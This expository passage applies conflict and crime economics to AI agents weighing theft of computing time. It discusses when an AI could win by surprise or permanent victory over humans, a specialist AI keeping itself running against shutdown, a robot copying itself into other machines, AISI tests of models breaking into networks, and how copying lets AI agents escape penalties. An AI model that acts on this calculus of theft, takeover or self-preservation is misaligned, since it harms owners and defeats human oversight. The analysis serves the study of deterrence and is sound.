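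The last condition is doubtful wherever bystanders can join in. Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya (2013) note in *Contest functions* that some empirical work finds the condition fails in many real contests.

### Guns and butter

In the contests above, the prize was fixed and whatever the agent earned by working was safe. The guns-and-butter model, which Haavelmo originated and Hirshleifer revived in 1988, drops both assumptions. Each side divides its resources between fighting (guns) and producing (butter), and the two sides fight over everything they produce.

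Let both sides have R units. Total output is B = (R − G₁) + (R − G₂), and side 1 expects to receive p₁B. Moving one more small unit from producing to fighting has two effects on side 1:

- Its chance of winning rises by m·p₁p₂/G₁, where p₂ = 1 − p₁. Multiplied by B, this is the gain.
- Total output falls by one unit. Side 1 would have kept that unit only with probability p₁, so p₁ is the cost.

Side 1 stops when the gain equals the cost, which gives

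G₁ = m·p₂B, and by the same reasoning G₂ = m·p₁B.

When the sides are identical, each wins half the time and B = 2(R − G). Substituting gives G = m(R − G), and therefore

G = R × m/(m + 1).

With 100 units each, the results are as follows.

| Decisiveness | Each spends on fighting | Total output | Each ends up with |
|---|---|---|---|
| m = 0.5 | 33 | 133 | 67 |
| m = 1 | 50 | 100 | 50 |
| m = 3 | 75 | 50 | 25 |

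When m = 1 and both sides spend 10 on fighting, each expects 90. A side that raises its effort to 11 wins 52.4 percent of an output of 179, which is 93.8, so it has a reason to arm further. When both spend 50, each expects 50, and a side that raises its effort to 51 gets 50.5 percent of 99, which is slightly less. Neither side then gains by changing its effort, although both would have 100 if they could trust each other to put all their resources into production.

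With m = 1, each agent puts 50 units of effort into fighting in the guns-and-butter model, compared with 25 in the contest for the idle machines. The prize in equilibrium is 100 units in both cases, but in the guns-and-butter model an agent gives up only half a unit for each unit of arming, instead of a whole one. This model suits agents whose earnings others can seize, while the fixed-prize contest suits an AI agent whose wages sit in an account that courts and banks protect.

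### When one side is richer

When one side has 140 units and the other 60, with m = 1, both choose the same fighting effort as long as each has enough resources for it. This is because the formula for G₁ contains total output and the other side's chance of winning, but not side 1's own resources. Each side puts 50 units into fighting, half the average endowment. That leaves the richer side 90 for production and the poorer side 10, so together they produce 100 and expect 50 each.

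This is the paradox of power. *The Paradox of Power* (Hirshleifer, 1991) attributes it to poorer contenders having a rational motive to fight harder. In the example, the poorer side puts 83 percent of its resources into fighting and the richer side 36 percent. Fighting removes the whole gap between them, but it doesn't make the poorer side better off, because that side would have had 60 with secure property.

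The equality no longer holds when the gap between endowments is wide. If the endowments are 180 and 20, the poorer side would like to spend more on fighting than it has, so it spends all 20. The richer side's best reply is to spend 43. The poorer side then wins about a third of the time and expects to end up with 43, more than double what it started with, while the richer side expects 94. The ratio between them falls from 9 to 1 to about 2 to 1, so a party with very little gains from lawlessness.

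However, Hirshleifer found that the richer side improves its relative position only when conflict is decisive enough. With the same 180 and 20 units but m = 4, the richer side spends 38 and expects to end with 132, while the poorer side expects to end with less than 10. The richer side's advantage grows from 9:1 to almost 14:1.

### When one side is the better producer

Suppose instead that both sides have 100 units, but side 1 makes four units of output from each unit of effort and side 2 makes one. With secure property they would have 400 and 100. Each unit that side 1 puts into fighting now costs four units of output, so it fights less. With m = 1, the two conditions become

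G₁ = p₂B/4 and G₂ = p₁B.

When m = 1, p₁/p₂ = G₁/G₂, so dividing one by the other gives G₂ = 2G₁. The better producer spends 42 units on fighting and the worse producer spends 83. Total output is 250. The better producer wins a third of the time, so it expects 83, while the worse producer expects 167.

The castaways Robinson and Xena ended up in a similar position, but this example also lets us measure side 1's incentive to improve. Before side 1 learned its better method, each side expected 50 units. Quadrupling its productivity brings side 1 an extra 33 units and its rival an extra 117. Skaperdas reports work by Gonzalez on a model with several periods, in which adopting a better technology can leave a country worse off, so it would refuse the technology even if it were free.

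Skaperdas sees the same pattern in the nomads of Central Asia who conquered richer settled states from Rome to China. He also mentions Ibn Khaldun's theory that such conquerors grow soft once they settle and then fall to the next wave. But these cases were chosen because they fit the model, and productive countries have often been powerful too. Skaperdas himself warns against taking the result literally.

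His formal reservations concern both results. If the two sides dislike risk, or if they produce different goods that are more useful together, the side with more resources also has more power under a wide range of conditions. Skaperdas had analysed the second case, a form of joint production, in 1992. In these richer models, higher productivity still tends to reduce a side's chance of winning, but the less productive side is not always stronger. The claim that good producers have more to lose by fighting is therefore more robust than the claim that wealth brings no advantage in a fight, which depends on special assumptions.

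### An AI that is better at both

Many people who worry about advanced AI expect it to outdo humans at both producing and fighting. The model can include this if one unit of the AI's fighting effort counts as s units of human effort. Let the AI also be b times as productive. With m = 1, the same steps as before give

p₁/p₂ = √(s/b),

as long as neither side has run out of resources. The AI wins more than half the time only if its advantage in fighting is greater than its advantage in producing. What counts is comparative advantage, as in trade, where a country may import something it could make better itself.

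Suppose the AI is twice as productive as humans and each side has 100 units of effort. If the AI is no better than humans at fighting, it wins 41 percent of the time. If it is twice as good, it wins half the time, and if it is four times as good, it wins 59 percent of the time. In that last case, it can expect to end up with 88 units of output. If property were secure, it would have 200.

In this example, the AI can't get above 200 by becoming even better at fighting. As its advantage grows, humans move more effort from production into resistance, until they produce nothing it could take. A strong AI would therefore prefer secure property, if available, to open conflict.

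That conclusion depends on two assumptions. The first is that humans see the conflict coming and have time to shift their effort. An AI that disarmed them first would face little resistance. The second is that the prize is only what the two sides produce in one period. If the winner also kept the land, power stations and machines for good, victory could be worth far more than 200. Pessimists about AI usually have a sudden and permanent victory in mind, so the model doesn't refute them. In the model, though, their conclusion requires surprise or permanence as well as superior strength.

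### Can the AI trust what it would need to win?

All these models treat fighting effort as something an agent can choose to spend. The economist Joshua Gans questions this for AI in *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (2017). He starts from a "jungle" model by Piccione and Rubinstein, in which a stronger agent can take everything from a weaker one without using up any resources, so m is in effect infinite. An AI whose goal is paperclips begins with no strength and has to use resources to gain it. It takes resources from the weakest person, spends some of them on becoming stronger, and moves on to the next. If each person holds more resources than the AI needs to overtake them, and what it has already taken is always enough for the next step, it ends up with everything.

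Gans then assumes that an AI can improve itself only by employing other AIs with specialised goals, and that becoming more powerful requires an AI that specialises in gaining power. To gain power, the paperclip AI would have to switch on an agent that is stronger than itself and has a different goal. That agent would take the paperclip AI's resources along with everyone else's. The paperclip AI faces the same problem that humans faced when they built it, so Gans concludes that it will never switch the specialist on. It will still employ research AIs, which can't seize anything, and get its resources by voluntary trade.

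Gans argues that even if the paperclip AI gave the specialist the goal of handing over everything it took, the specialist could never be certain it had finished. Being switched off is irreversible, so the specialist would keep itself running and keep gathering power in case someone needed more, using resources that the paperclip AI wanted for paperclips.

The assumption that an AI can't improve itself directly is harder to defend. Gans accepts that the danger returns if an AI can become more capable while keeping its original goal, and he says his paper can't settle whether that is possible. Copying raises a similar problem, because a copy that wants the same paperclips to exist has no conflict of interest with the original. Omohundro's chess robot, for example, broke into other machines to copy itself. Gans's argument also depends on the AI being wiser than its makers, since the story begins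 with a human switching on something he couldn't control.

Even if the specialist has different goals, "never" is too strong unless betrayal is certain. Suppose the agent that could have 100 units by working or 130 by stealing needs a helper for the theft, who might betray it and leave it with nothing. Theft still yields more on average than working if the chance of betrayal is below about 23 percent, because 77 percent of 130 is about 100. Gans has identified a real drawback of taking that the contest formulas leave out. Its size depends on how well AI systems can control each other, and a system that was good at controlling its helpers would have less reason to refrain from taking.

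### Estimates from data

In 2006, Garfinkel and Skaperdas knew of no estimates of a conflict technology from data. Researchers have since made some, mostly from battles. Hwang built a formula that includes the ratio and difference forms as limiting cases, fitted it to seventeenth-century European and Second World War battles, and also estimated decisiveness. According to Jia and Skaperdas, he concluded that the ratio form fits the seventeenth-century battles. In 2008, Jia compared formulas on basketball results and found that one similar to the difference form, with normally distributed luck, fitted best.

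Measuring effort is the main difficulty. The battle data that most researchers use contain ratings by historians who already knew who had won. For much of the Second World War, the data give only the ratio of the two sides' strength, so they can't be used to test a formula based on differences. Effort also changes with how the contest is going. A commander who is winning may hold back reserves, and a basketball coach with a big lead rests his best players. Jia dropped games in which one team led by at least 20 points after three quarters, and all games after the end of March, when teams may already know where they will finish.

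Effort may not be the largest influence on who wins. Jia and Skaperdas report a 2002 study by Rotte and Schmidt in which better leadership raised an attacker's chance of winning a battle by about 45 percentage points and better morale raised it by about 27. Increasing the ratio of attackers to defenders by one, for example from 2:1 to 3:1, raised it by only about 5. The figures for leadership and morale are probably too high, because people are tempted to credit winners with good leaders.

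Later work estimates what makes a country's effort effective. *The Effective Power of Military Coalitions* uses data on the escalation and outcomes of international disputes, and finds that population and economic characteristics matter most and the type of government matters less. *Modeling "Effectiveness" in International Relations* (2015) finds that moving first brings little advantage in wars between states but a substantial one in lesser disputes.

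It is hard to settle with data which formula to use. Jia and colleagues cite a survey in which Batchelder concluded that telling two of the leading formulas apart would take an unrealistic number of observations. None of these estimates concerns theft or computer break-ins, so the decisiveness, m, of an attempt to take computing time is a guess. An analyst can still try several values of m and see whether the prediction changes. Against a guard of 25 units, the agent in the first table attacks whether m is 0.5, 1 or 3. Against a guard of 100, it attacks only if m is below 1, so the prediction depends on the guess.

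## Adding what owners spend on defence

So far the owner's guard has been fixed at either 25 or 100 units. Real owners choose how much to spend on it with possible attackers in mind. Predicting what an attacker will do therefore also requires predicting what the owner will spend.

Grossman and Kim's *Swords or Plowshares?* (1995) models spending on defence separately from spending on attack. In the guns-and-butter model, the same guns serve both to take and to hold. Grossman and Kim split them into offensive weapons for predation and fortifications that protect against it. Owners build their fortifications first, and potential attackers then decide how much to spend on weapons. The model can have a "nonaggressive equilibrium", a stable outcome in which nobody spends anything on weapons and all property is fully secure. People in this equilibrium may be as greedy as anyone else, but they don't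 attack because the fortifications are strong enough that attacking doesn't pay.

### A simplified case

The case below keeps the order of moves but is much simpler than Grossman and Kim's model. An owner has 100 units of computing time and spends D on defending them. An attacker sees D, spends A on the attack and takes the share aA/(aA + D). The number a is attack effectiveness, or how much one unit of attack achieves against one unit of defence. Each unit of attack costs the attacker w in lost earnings, so the attack brings it a net gain of

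100 × aA/(aA + D) − wA.

The first small unit of attack takes 100a/D. The owner deters the attack completely by bringing this down to w, which requires spending

D = 100a/w.

Against a weaker defence, the marginal rule leads the attacker to choose A so that aA + D = 10√(aD/w). The owner keeps the share D/(aA + D). After paying for its defence, it ends up with

10√(wD/a) − D,

which is largest at D = 25w/a. Spending more than 100a/w is pointless, because nobody attacks by then. If a/w is at most one half, the owner reaches that point before returns on defence run out, so it chooses full deterrence. If a/w is greater than one half, the owner spends 25w/a and puts up with an attack.

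| Attack effectiveness (a) | Attacker's wage (w) | Defence | Attack | Owner ends up with | Attacker's net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1 | 40 | 0 | 60 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| 2 | 1 | 12.5 | 18.75 | 12.5 | 56.25 |
| 1 | 2 | 50 | 0 | 50 | 0 |

In the second row, the owner loses half its store and spends 25 on defence, which leaves 25. It could stop the attack only by spending 100, the value of everything it is protecting. In the third row, it loses three quarters.

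With w at 1, defence spending rises with attack effectiveness, a, until a reaches 0.5, where the owner spends 50, and then falls. An analyst therefore can't conclude that the danger is small because an owner spends little on defence, since the threat may be either weak or too strong to be worth resisting.

The last row has the same attack effectiveness as the second, but the attacker now earns 2 for each unit of work. The attack ends, but only because the owner also raises its defence. If the owner left its defence at 25, the attacker would still spend about 10 units on attacking. The higher wage halves the defence needed for full deterrence, from 100 to 50, and the owner now prefers to deter the attack completely.

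The attacker's raise is worth 25 units to the owner, so the owner would gain by paying anything less than that to bring it about. In *Human Capital and Predation*, Grossman and Kim (1998) similarly find that an education policy can lower the cost of deterring predation, or make deterrence possible where it wasn't before. Field data are needed to show whether better pay reduces violence in practice.

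### Why the defence has to come first

Whether agents refrain from attacking depends on the order of moves. In Grossman's 2001 model, two agents each guard their own property and challenge the other's, and both choose their efforts at the same time. No claim is fully secure, because if nobody attacked, owners would not defend their property, and attacking it would then be worthwhile.

Each agent in that model keeps a fraction 1/(1 + a) of its property, however much it has. The simplified case gives the same fraction if both sides move at once and w is 1. With a at 0.4, the owner and the attacker each spend about 20 units. The owner keeps 71 percent of its store and ends up with 51 units after subtracting what it spends on defence. When it moves first, it ends up with 60, which is 9 units more, even though it spends twice as much on defence.

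To get this benefit, the owner needs a defence that the attacker can see and that the owner won't later withdraw. Grossman explicitly assumes the second condition by treating the choice as irreversible. A stone wall fits better than a watchman, whom the owner can dismiss once the neighbourhood seems quiet. Computer defences are often invisible from outside, and an attacker that must guess D acts much as if both sides were moving at once.

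Owners don't always have to provide all of D themselves. Grossman notes that legal ownership or a custom of respecting other people's property can work like extra defence. If custom supplied 15 of the 40 units needed when a is 0.4, the owner would have to spend only 25. If it supplied all 40, the owner wouldn't need to spend anything on defence.

### Attackers with something to lose

The attacker in the simplified case risks only its effort. Grossman (2004), in *Peace and War in Territorial Disputes*, considers two states that also risk what they already hold. They can fight over a territory, or they can divide it, fortify the new border and promise not to attack. A deal that both sides would like can still fail because one of them will later gain by breaking it, which is called a commitment problem.

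Suppose the territory is worth 100 and attack is twice as effective as fortification. To stop an attacker with nothing at stake, a state would need fortifications costing 200. But a state that already holds half the territory gives up a sure 50 when it goes to war for the whole, so each state needs to spend only 17 on fortifications to make both promises not to attack credible. Each ends up with 33, compared with an average of 25 from fighting.

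In this model, a fortified peace is better than war as long as attack is less than about 2.9 times as effective as fortification. The border needs no fortifications if a counterattack would be at least 41 percent as effective, per unit spent, as the original attack. Grossman assumes that both states know all these numbers, so neither can take the other by surprise. He also assumes at first that fortifications never wear out, but lists their decay or obsolescence among the things that can make peace harder to reach.

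An AI agent whose own store of resources is within the owner's reach is in a similar position to one of these states. The owner can spend less to deter it than to deter an agent that has nothing, even if no third party threatens punishment.

### What defence costs when no attack comes

When a is 0.4 and w is 1, nobody steals anything, but the owner still spends 40 of their 100 units on defence, so a count of thefts would miss the whole loss. Skaperdas and Vaidya argue that the costs of conflict considerably exceed the usual estimates of deadweight costs, the losses economists traditionally study, such as those from taxes and monopoly.

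Perfect security can use up more resources than widespread theft. At a = 0.5, the owner loses nothing to the attacker but spends 50 units on defence. At a = 2, the attacker takes three quarters of the store, but the two sides together spend only about 31 units on attack and defence. Their combined spending is highest, at 56 units, when a is two thirds and neither side has a large advantage.

Trager (2024), in *The Offense Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, argues that under certain conditions a greater advantage for attack can lead to better outcomes, contrary to the common view in international relations that it makes the world more dangerous and more wasteful. The simplified case supports this only in the narrow sense that combined spending falls once a is above two thirds. But the attacker gets all the benefit, and the owner ends up with less and less. The calculation also assumes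 the 100 units already exist, although an owner who expected to lose three quarters of a store might never have built it up.

Owners sometimes do better to tolerate some theft. Grossman and Kim (1995), in *Predation and Accumulation*, follow two family lines over generations, a potential predator and its prey. While the predators are relatively poor, the prey tolerate their raids. The raids make the predators richer and the prey's property less secure, until one generation of prey finds it worthwhile to build enough fortifications to stop the raids. That generation's property is safe, but it accumulates capital more slowly than the generations that tolerated theft. Grossman and Kim (1996), in *Inequality, Predation and Welfare*, describe a case in which the privileged tolerate predation by the unprivileged and everyone's consumption is as high as possible.

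Farm fences show how much owners can spend on defence. *Barbed Wire* (Hornbeck, 2010) cites figures from 1872, when fences in the United States were worth about as much as all the country's livestock or all its railroads. Repairing them cost more each year than all levels of government collected in taxes.

### Barbed wire on the American plains

Those fences mostly kept other people's animals out. In many places, a farmer without a "lawful fence" had no right to compensation when a neighbour's cattle trampled the crop. Timber was scarce on the plains, so farmers settled near woodland or went without fences. Joseph Glidden patented a practical barbed wire in 1874, and its price fell from $20 per hundred pounds that year to $1.80 in 1897. In Iowa, a rod (about five metres) of wooden fence cost around a dollar in 1871, while barbed wire fence cost less than 30 cents a rod by 1885.

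In the simplified case, cheaper defence lowers a, because the owner's money buys more protection against each unit the attacker spends. Hornbeck adds the farmer's decision to invest. If clearing a field costs 60 and the crop will be worth 100, a farmer who expects to lose half the crop won't clear the field, but one who expects to lose a fifth will. Better protection should therefore increase production as well as reduce losses.

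To test this, Hornbeck used census data from 1870 to 1920 for counties in six plains states. Barbed wire should have mattered most where there was no wood, so he compared changes in counties with no woodland with changes in counties that had 6 percent, about enough for each farm to have its own timber plot. From 1880 to 1900, as barbed wire spread, the share of farmland that farmers had improved rose by 19 percentage points more in the woodless counties. The changes did not differ substantially in the decade before or the two decades after, and they differed little between counties with 6 and 12 percent woodland.

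Crop yields also rose by 23 percent more in the woodless counties between 1880 and 1890. The entire gain came from crops that cattle can easily ruin, such as corn and wheat, while hay, which withstands cattle better, yielded no more than before. Hornbeck estimates that land values rose by $103 million, about 0.9 percent of the country's output in 1880.

Legal protection without fences seems to have done little. In 1871, Nebraska made livestock owners liable for damage to unfenced crops, but farmers on the frontier found it hard to prove damage and collect payment. Over the next decade, the improved share of farmland in the state's woodless counties fell by 22 percentage points relative to counties with 6 percent woodland. It rose by 29 points in the 1880s, when barbed wire arrived.

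Barbed wire also helped farmers manage their own cattle, so some of the gains may have come from that rather than from protection against neighbours. Hornbeck thinks this was not the main cause. Easier management should have led farmers to raise crops and cattle side by side, but the most affected counties specialised in one or the other, and he found little sign that cattle production rose.

The bigger difficulty in applying the study to predation is that cattle aren't strategic. People did cut fences, and the conflicts over this lasted until the late 1880s, but most of the damage was a by-product of grazing. A cow doesn't try harder to get in because the fence has improved, but a thief might. The study is therefore good evidence that cheap protection encourages production, and weaker evidence about how much protection it takes to discourage a determined attacker.

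### Whether defence only moves the attack

An attacker that finds one owner too well protected can go back to work or attack someone else. If it attacks someone else, the first owner's defence has only moved the attack.

Suppose two owners have 100 units each, one attacker can go after only one of them, and a and w are both 1. If each owner spends 25 on defence, the attacker has no reason to prefer either. Each owner ends up with 25 if attacked and 75 if not, an average of 50. By spending one more unit, an owner can make sure that the attacker chooses the other. The owner who spends more then has 74 for certain, the other has 25, and the attacker gains as much as before.

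The neighbour can reply by spending 27. Either owner would spend up to 75 to avoid being the target, since that would still leave it with 25. If each makes its level of defence unpredictable to the other, both end up with 25 on average, the same as if each were certain to be attacked. If they acted together, they would each spend only about 6, share any loss to the attacker, and have about 56 left.

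*Producers and Predators* (1998) reaches a related conclusion about societies in which people choose whether to produce or to prey on others. The social cost of predation depends fundamentally on whether producers decide about guarding individually or collectively. In Grossman and Kim's work on education, the well-off who decide individually also prefer a different school policy, one that reduces the number of poor people, and so of predators, but does nothing for those who remain poor.

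Defence doesn't always shift the attack to someone else. If a is 0.4, both owners find it worthwhile to spend 40, so the attacker has no weaker target and goes back to work. Hidden defences protect the neighbours too, because an attacker that can't tell which houses have a silent alarm has less reason to rob any of them. An AI agent that can run many copies of itself may not have to choose between victims, in which case a weaker neighbour offers little protection.

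Displacement could also affect the barbed wire results. Cattle that fences kept out of the woodless counties might have wandered into wooded ones and widened the gap between the two groups. The effect was probably small, since farmers in the wooded counties could already afford fences.

### Attack and defence in computing

For an AI agent that wants computing time, most of the cost of an attack may be running a model. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests models' ability to attack simulated company networks. In April 2026, AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) gives the results for a much harder network with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. Both Astra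 models broke into it without human help in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

The network took five months to design, build and secure, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026), and the attacks took much less time.

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
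| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

Many real targets would be harder to break into. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, lists the test's limits. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and no person or AI was watching the network and responding to intrusions. One group of Windows protections was off, the software lacked the latest security updates, and the small network had no cloud services or real users. A configuration mistake also gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. But AISI said that larger budgets, better supporting software or a human guide could improve the models' results.

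Attempts can be far cheaper with other models. The Decoder's *open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* gives AISI's figures for a fixed-length test on its earlier networks. Each attempt cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with the Chinese model GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, whether or not it succeeded.

At $168 for a break-in, stealing 100 units of computing time doesn't pay if each is worth $1, but it does if each is worth $10, the attempt is sure to succeed and nobody responds. Each fall in the price of a break-in makes more targets worth attacking. Attack effectiveness is harder to work out from these figures, because it also depends on what the defence cost, and the five months include the work of building the simulation. For a similar price, the owner can also have one of the same models attack its own network, then close the gaps the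 model finds.

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, studied what happens when both sides invest more. In simple models of ground invasions and of cyberattacks that exploit software flaws, increased investment by both sides favours the attacker when spending is low and the defender once spending is high enough.

A calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose a program has ten flaws, and the attacker and the owner have the same independent chance of finding each one. The attacker gets in if it finds at least one flaw that the owner has not found and fixed. If the chance of finding each flaw is 10 percent, the attacker gets in 61 percent of the time. If the chance is 50 percent, the attacker gets in 94 percent of the time. If it is 99 percent, the attacker gets in only about 9 percent of the time, because the owner has fixed almost all the flaws.

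The drop in the chance of a break-in depends on the owner fixing the flaws it finds. If the owner fixes only half of them, the chance starts slightly higher, at 63 percent, and rises to 99 percent and then 99.9 percent as both sides get better at searching. Better tools for finding flaws then help mainly the attacker, and the owner would gain more by spending its next unit of effort on repairs than on searching.

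## Adding detection and punishment

Defence makes a theft harder to carry out, but an owner can also rely on someone finding and punishing the thief afterwards. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay first published in 1968, gave the standard model of how this affects the decision to steal. He assumes that people commit an offence if they expect to gain more from it than from using their time and other resources in another way. Criminals then have the same basic motives as other people but face different gains and losses. Becker thought this made special theories of the criminal mind unnecessary. It also means the model can cover any agent that responds to incentives.

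### The detection threshold

Suppose a theft takes 20 units of the agent's effort, which would have earned 20 in paid work, and brings in 100 units of computing time. If someone catches the agent, it loses the haul and pays a fine of 200. With a detection probability of q, the theft changes the agent's total by an average of

(1 − q) × 100 − q × 200 − 20 = 80 − 300q.

Theft therefore pays only if q is below 80/300, or about 27 percent. For a haul B, a fine F and x units of effort that could have earned a wage w each, the threshold is (B − wx)/(B + F). A higher wage lowers the threshold. If the agent could earn 3 per unit of work, it would give up 60 in earnings to steal, and theft would pay only if q were below about 13 percent.

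Police often do worse than that, clearing less than 15 percent of property crimes, according to Arnold Ventures, an American philanthropic organisation. At 15 percent, the agent in the example gains 35 on average by stealing, and only a fine above 433 would deter it. Most people in places with such clearance rates still don't steal, and conscience, habit or decent wages must be much of the reason.

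### Certainty, severity and cost

An enforcer can raise either the chance of catching a thief or the penalty. Catching thieves takes police and courts, but a fine mostly moves money from the offender to someone else. Becker concluded that if offenders were risk-neutral, the cheapest policy would be to catch very few of them and impose enormous fines on those caught. In the example, a fine of 7,900 would deter theft even if the enforcer caught only 1 percent of thieves.

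The comparison depends on the agent's attitude to risk. If two penalties have the same average loss, a risk-averse agent is deterred more by the rarer, more severe one. Suppose an agent has 420 units saved and values any total at its square root, which makes it risk-averse. It ends up with 520 if it only works and 600 if it steals and gets away with it. A 20 percent chance of losing 300 of that 600 and a 10 percent chance of losing all of it both have an average loss of 60. Working is worth 22.8 to the agent. Theft is worth 23.1 under the 20 percent chance, so the agent steals, but only 22.0 under the 10 percent chance, so it works.

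Judges had long believed that the chance of conviction deters people more than the sentence does. Becker showed that in his model this is true only of offenders who like risk, and he inferred that many do. But his "punishment" includes everything the offender loses by being convicted. In the running example, a caught thief loses the haul as well as the fine. If q is 10 percent, raising it to 11 percent adds 3 units to the thief's expected loss, while raising the fine by a tenth adds only 2. A risk-neutral agent will then respond more to the chance of being caught than to the size of the fine, so the judges could be right even if offenders don't like risk.

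The effects of certainty and severity also depend on each other. Adding 100 units to the fine costs a thief 25 on average if q is 25 percent, but only 1 if q is 1 percent. *Getting Deterrence Right* (Cambridge University Press, 2025) criticises most deterrence research for missing this interaction, and adds the speed of punishment as a third factor.

### Agents with nothing to lose

A fine of 7,900 deters only an agent that could pay it. Becker accepted that fines are not enough when the harm exceeds what the offender owns, and he cited a study in which about half of the people convicted of minor crimes couldn't pay their fines. He used this limit on fines to explain why states also imprison people.

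The agent in the example can't pay 200 out of its current earnings either. After spending 20 units of effort on the theft, it earns only 80 from work, so it would need savings of 120 to cover the rest. The threshold depends on how much the enforcer can take.

| What a caught thief loses besides the haul | Theft pays if q is below |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 80% |
| 80 units (its wages for the period) | 44% |
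| 200 units | 27% |
| 700 units | 10% |
| 7,900 units | 1% |

An agent that owns nothing an enforcer could seize risks only the 20 units it would have made by working. To deter it, an enforcer would have to catch at least four out of five thieves.

AI agents are close to the top row. *Operational Agency* (2026) explains that under current law an AI is property, has no rights or duties, and so can't be directly liable for anything. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) doubts that making AI systems legal persons would solve the problem, because they have no bodies or humanlike feelings for a penalty to act on. That doubt seems overstated, because in Becker's model a penalty only has to leave the offender with less of what it wants. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) similarly argues that a competent agent will refrain from an act if the sanction sets back its goal, whether or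 not it is conscious.

Their main worry is that the wrong agent will be punished. They imagine a user in 2030 who lets an assistant speed up a slow internet connection. The assistant makes seventeen copies of itself and brings in agents built on other companies' models. Three months later the FBI calls, because the home network has been using other people's access points, including a defence contractor's. The small agents that surveyed those access points no longer exist, and nobody admits to running the agent that approved the plan.

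Copying weakens a penalty even when the enforcer finds the culprit. Suppose ten copies of an AI agent share one goal and the enforcer deletes the copy it catches. If the others can replace it for 5 units, the penalty is only 5, and theft is profitable whenever q is below 76 percent. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) says that AI agents lack "identity friction". People can't easily change their fingerprints and everyone they know to escape a sanction, but software can start again under another name.

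### Proposals for giving agents something to lose

Many proposals would make people pay instead. According to *Agents of Chaos* (2026), courts could hold a company that develops agents liable for a defective design, or make it give up profits it gained unjustly at others' expense. But no settled legal doctrine covers the failures of autonomous agents.

Liability works best when the owner decides whether the agent steals. An owner who keeps the stolen computing time and pays the fine faces the 27 percent threshold. If the agent acts alone and doesn't care about the owner's money, its own threshold stays at 80 percent. The fine can then deter theft only by getting the owner to watch the agent. With q at 25 percent and a fine of 200, an owner who gains nothing from the theft should be willing to spend up to 50 units to prevent it. Arbel and colleagues expect holding people liable to fall short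 because agents will make more and more decisions that no human reviews.

Making the AI the defendant instead of its owner could be worse. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) warns that victims might win cases against AI systems with no assets while the companies behind them escape liability. It mentions compulsory insurance as one safeguard. Insurance would compensate the victims, but it would deter theft only if premiums rose for badly behaved agents and were paid by someone able to control the agent.

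A bond gives the agent something to lose from the start. *The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy* (2026) suggests that agents deposit computing credits and forfeit them if they break a contract, or that a third party hold their pay until someone has checked the work. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* calls a similar fund a "digital peculium", after the property that Roman slaves managed for their masters. In the running example, an agent with no other assets would need to post a bond of 300 if q were 20 percent.

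Bonds also burden honest agents. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) models an agent that sells services and can at any moment cheat its customers, abandon its name and start again under a new one. A larger stake makes cheating less attractive, but it also makes honest work more expensive and can change how much effort the agent puts into it. If tying up 300 units in a bond costs 15 per period, an agent that earns 100 keeps 85.

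Reputation can serve as a bond that nobody has to deposit, because an agent with a good record gets more business. But Gatta and colleagues point out that customers also trust such an agent with more money, which it could steal. Its reputation restrains it only if rebuilding one would be expensive. If a new identity and a usable record cost 30 units, the agent in the example steals whenever q is below about 62 percent.

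An enforcer could also cut off what an agent needs to operate. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* lists access to communication networks, bank accounts and computing power. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026) would let a system permanently withdraw an owner's right to deploy new agents, as well as take collateral and lower reputation. Banning the owner deals with copies better than deleting a single copy does, provided the owner can't return under a different name.

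Arbel and colleagues propose the most elaborate solution, an "A-corp", which is a company that people own and AI systems run. It holds money and computing power, and it acts only through a digital certificate, so a court can trace each act to the company and its owners. The AI managers have good reason to share control only with systems that share their goals, because any other system might waste the company's resources or get it fined. Companies whose managers choose badly run out of money. Arbel and colleagues expect the surviving companies to behave like single agents with coherent goals and something to lose.

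The A-corp scheme relies on agents needing the company's resources. An agent that can easily steal computing time elsewhere loses less when a court fines its company, so the scheme deters it less. The scheme would work better alongside checks by the firms that sell computing power.

### Whether the enforcer will carry out the threat

A threat to punish theft is credible only if, once the theft has happened, the enforcer would rather punish than accept the loss. Suppose an agent steals 100 units, and the owner would have to spend 30 to trace it and bring a case. The owner will go ahead if it can recover the 100 units. If the agent has already used them and has nothing else, the owner would lose another 30 by pursuing the case, so the owner does better to drop the matter. An agent that foresees this can ignore the threat, however severe the official penalty.

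The same problem arises when the enforcer depends on the offender. If an agent earns its operator 500 units a month and steals 100 from a stranger, switching it off costs the operator far more than the theft did, so the operator would prefer a quiet warning. Outsiders should therefore give little weight to a company's promise to shut down a profitable agent unless someone else can force the company to keep it.

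Fines are a more credible threat than prison because the enforcer gains from collecting them, whereas prisons cost it money. Forfeiting a bond is more credible still, since whoever holds the bond only has to keep it. An enforcer may also punish at a loss to deter later thieves, but that makes sense only if it cares enough about the future.

### Who pays for enforcement, and who restrains the enforcer

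Suppose ten owners could hire an investigator for 20 units, and the drop in theft would save each of them 5, or 50 in total. No owner would gain by paying the 20 alone, and each would prefer the others to pay. Enforcement is a public good, meaning people benefit from it whether or not they contribute.

Boyce and Bruner (2009) find an extreme version of this problem in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*. Their players can produce, arm themselves or contribute to the common protection of property. As in the guns-and-butter model, players can use weapons for both attack and defence. Common protection helps a player keep its own goods but makes theft harder for everyone, including that player. When all players choose at the same time, nobody contributes to common protection.

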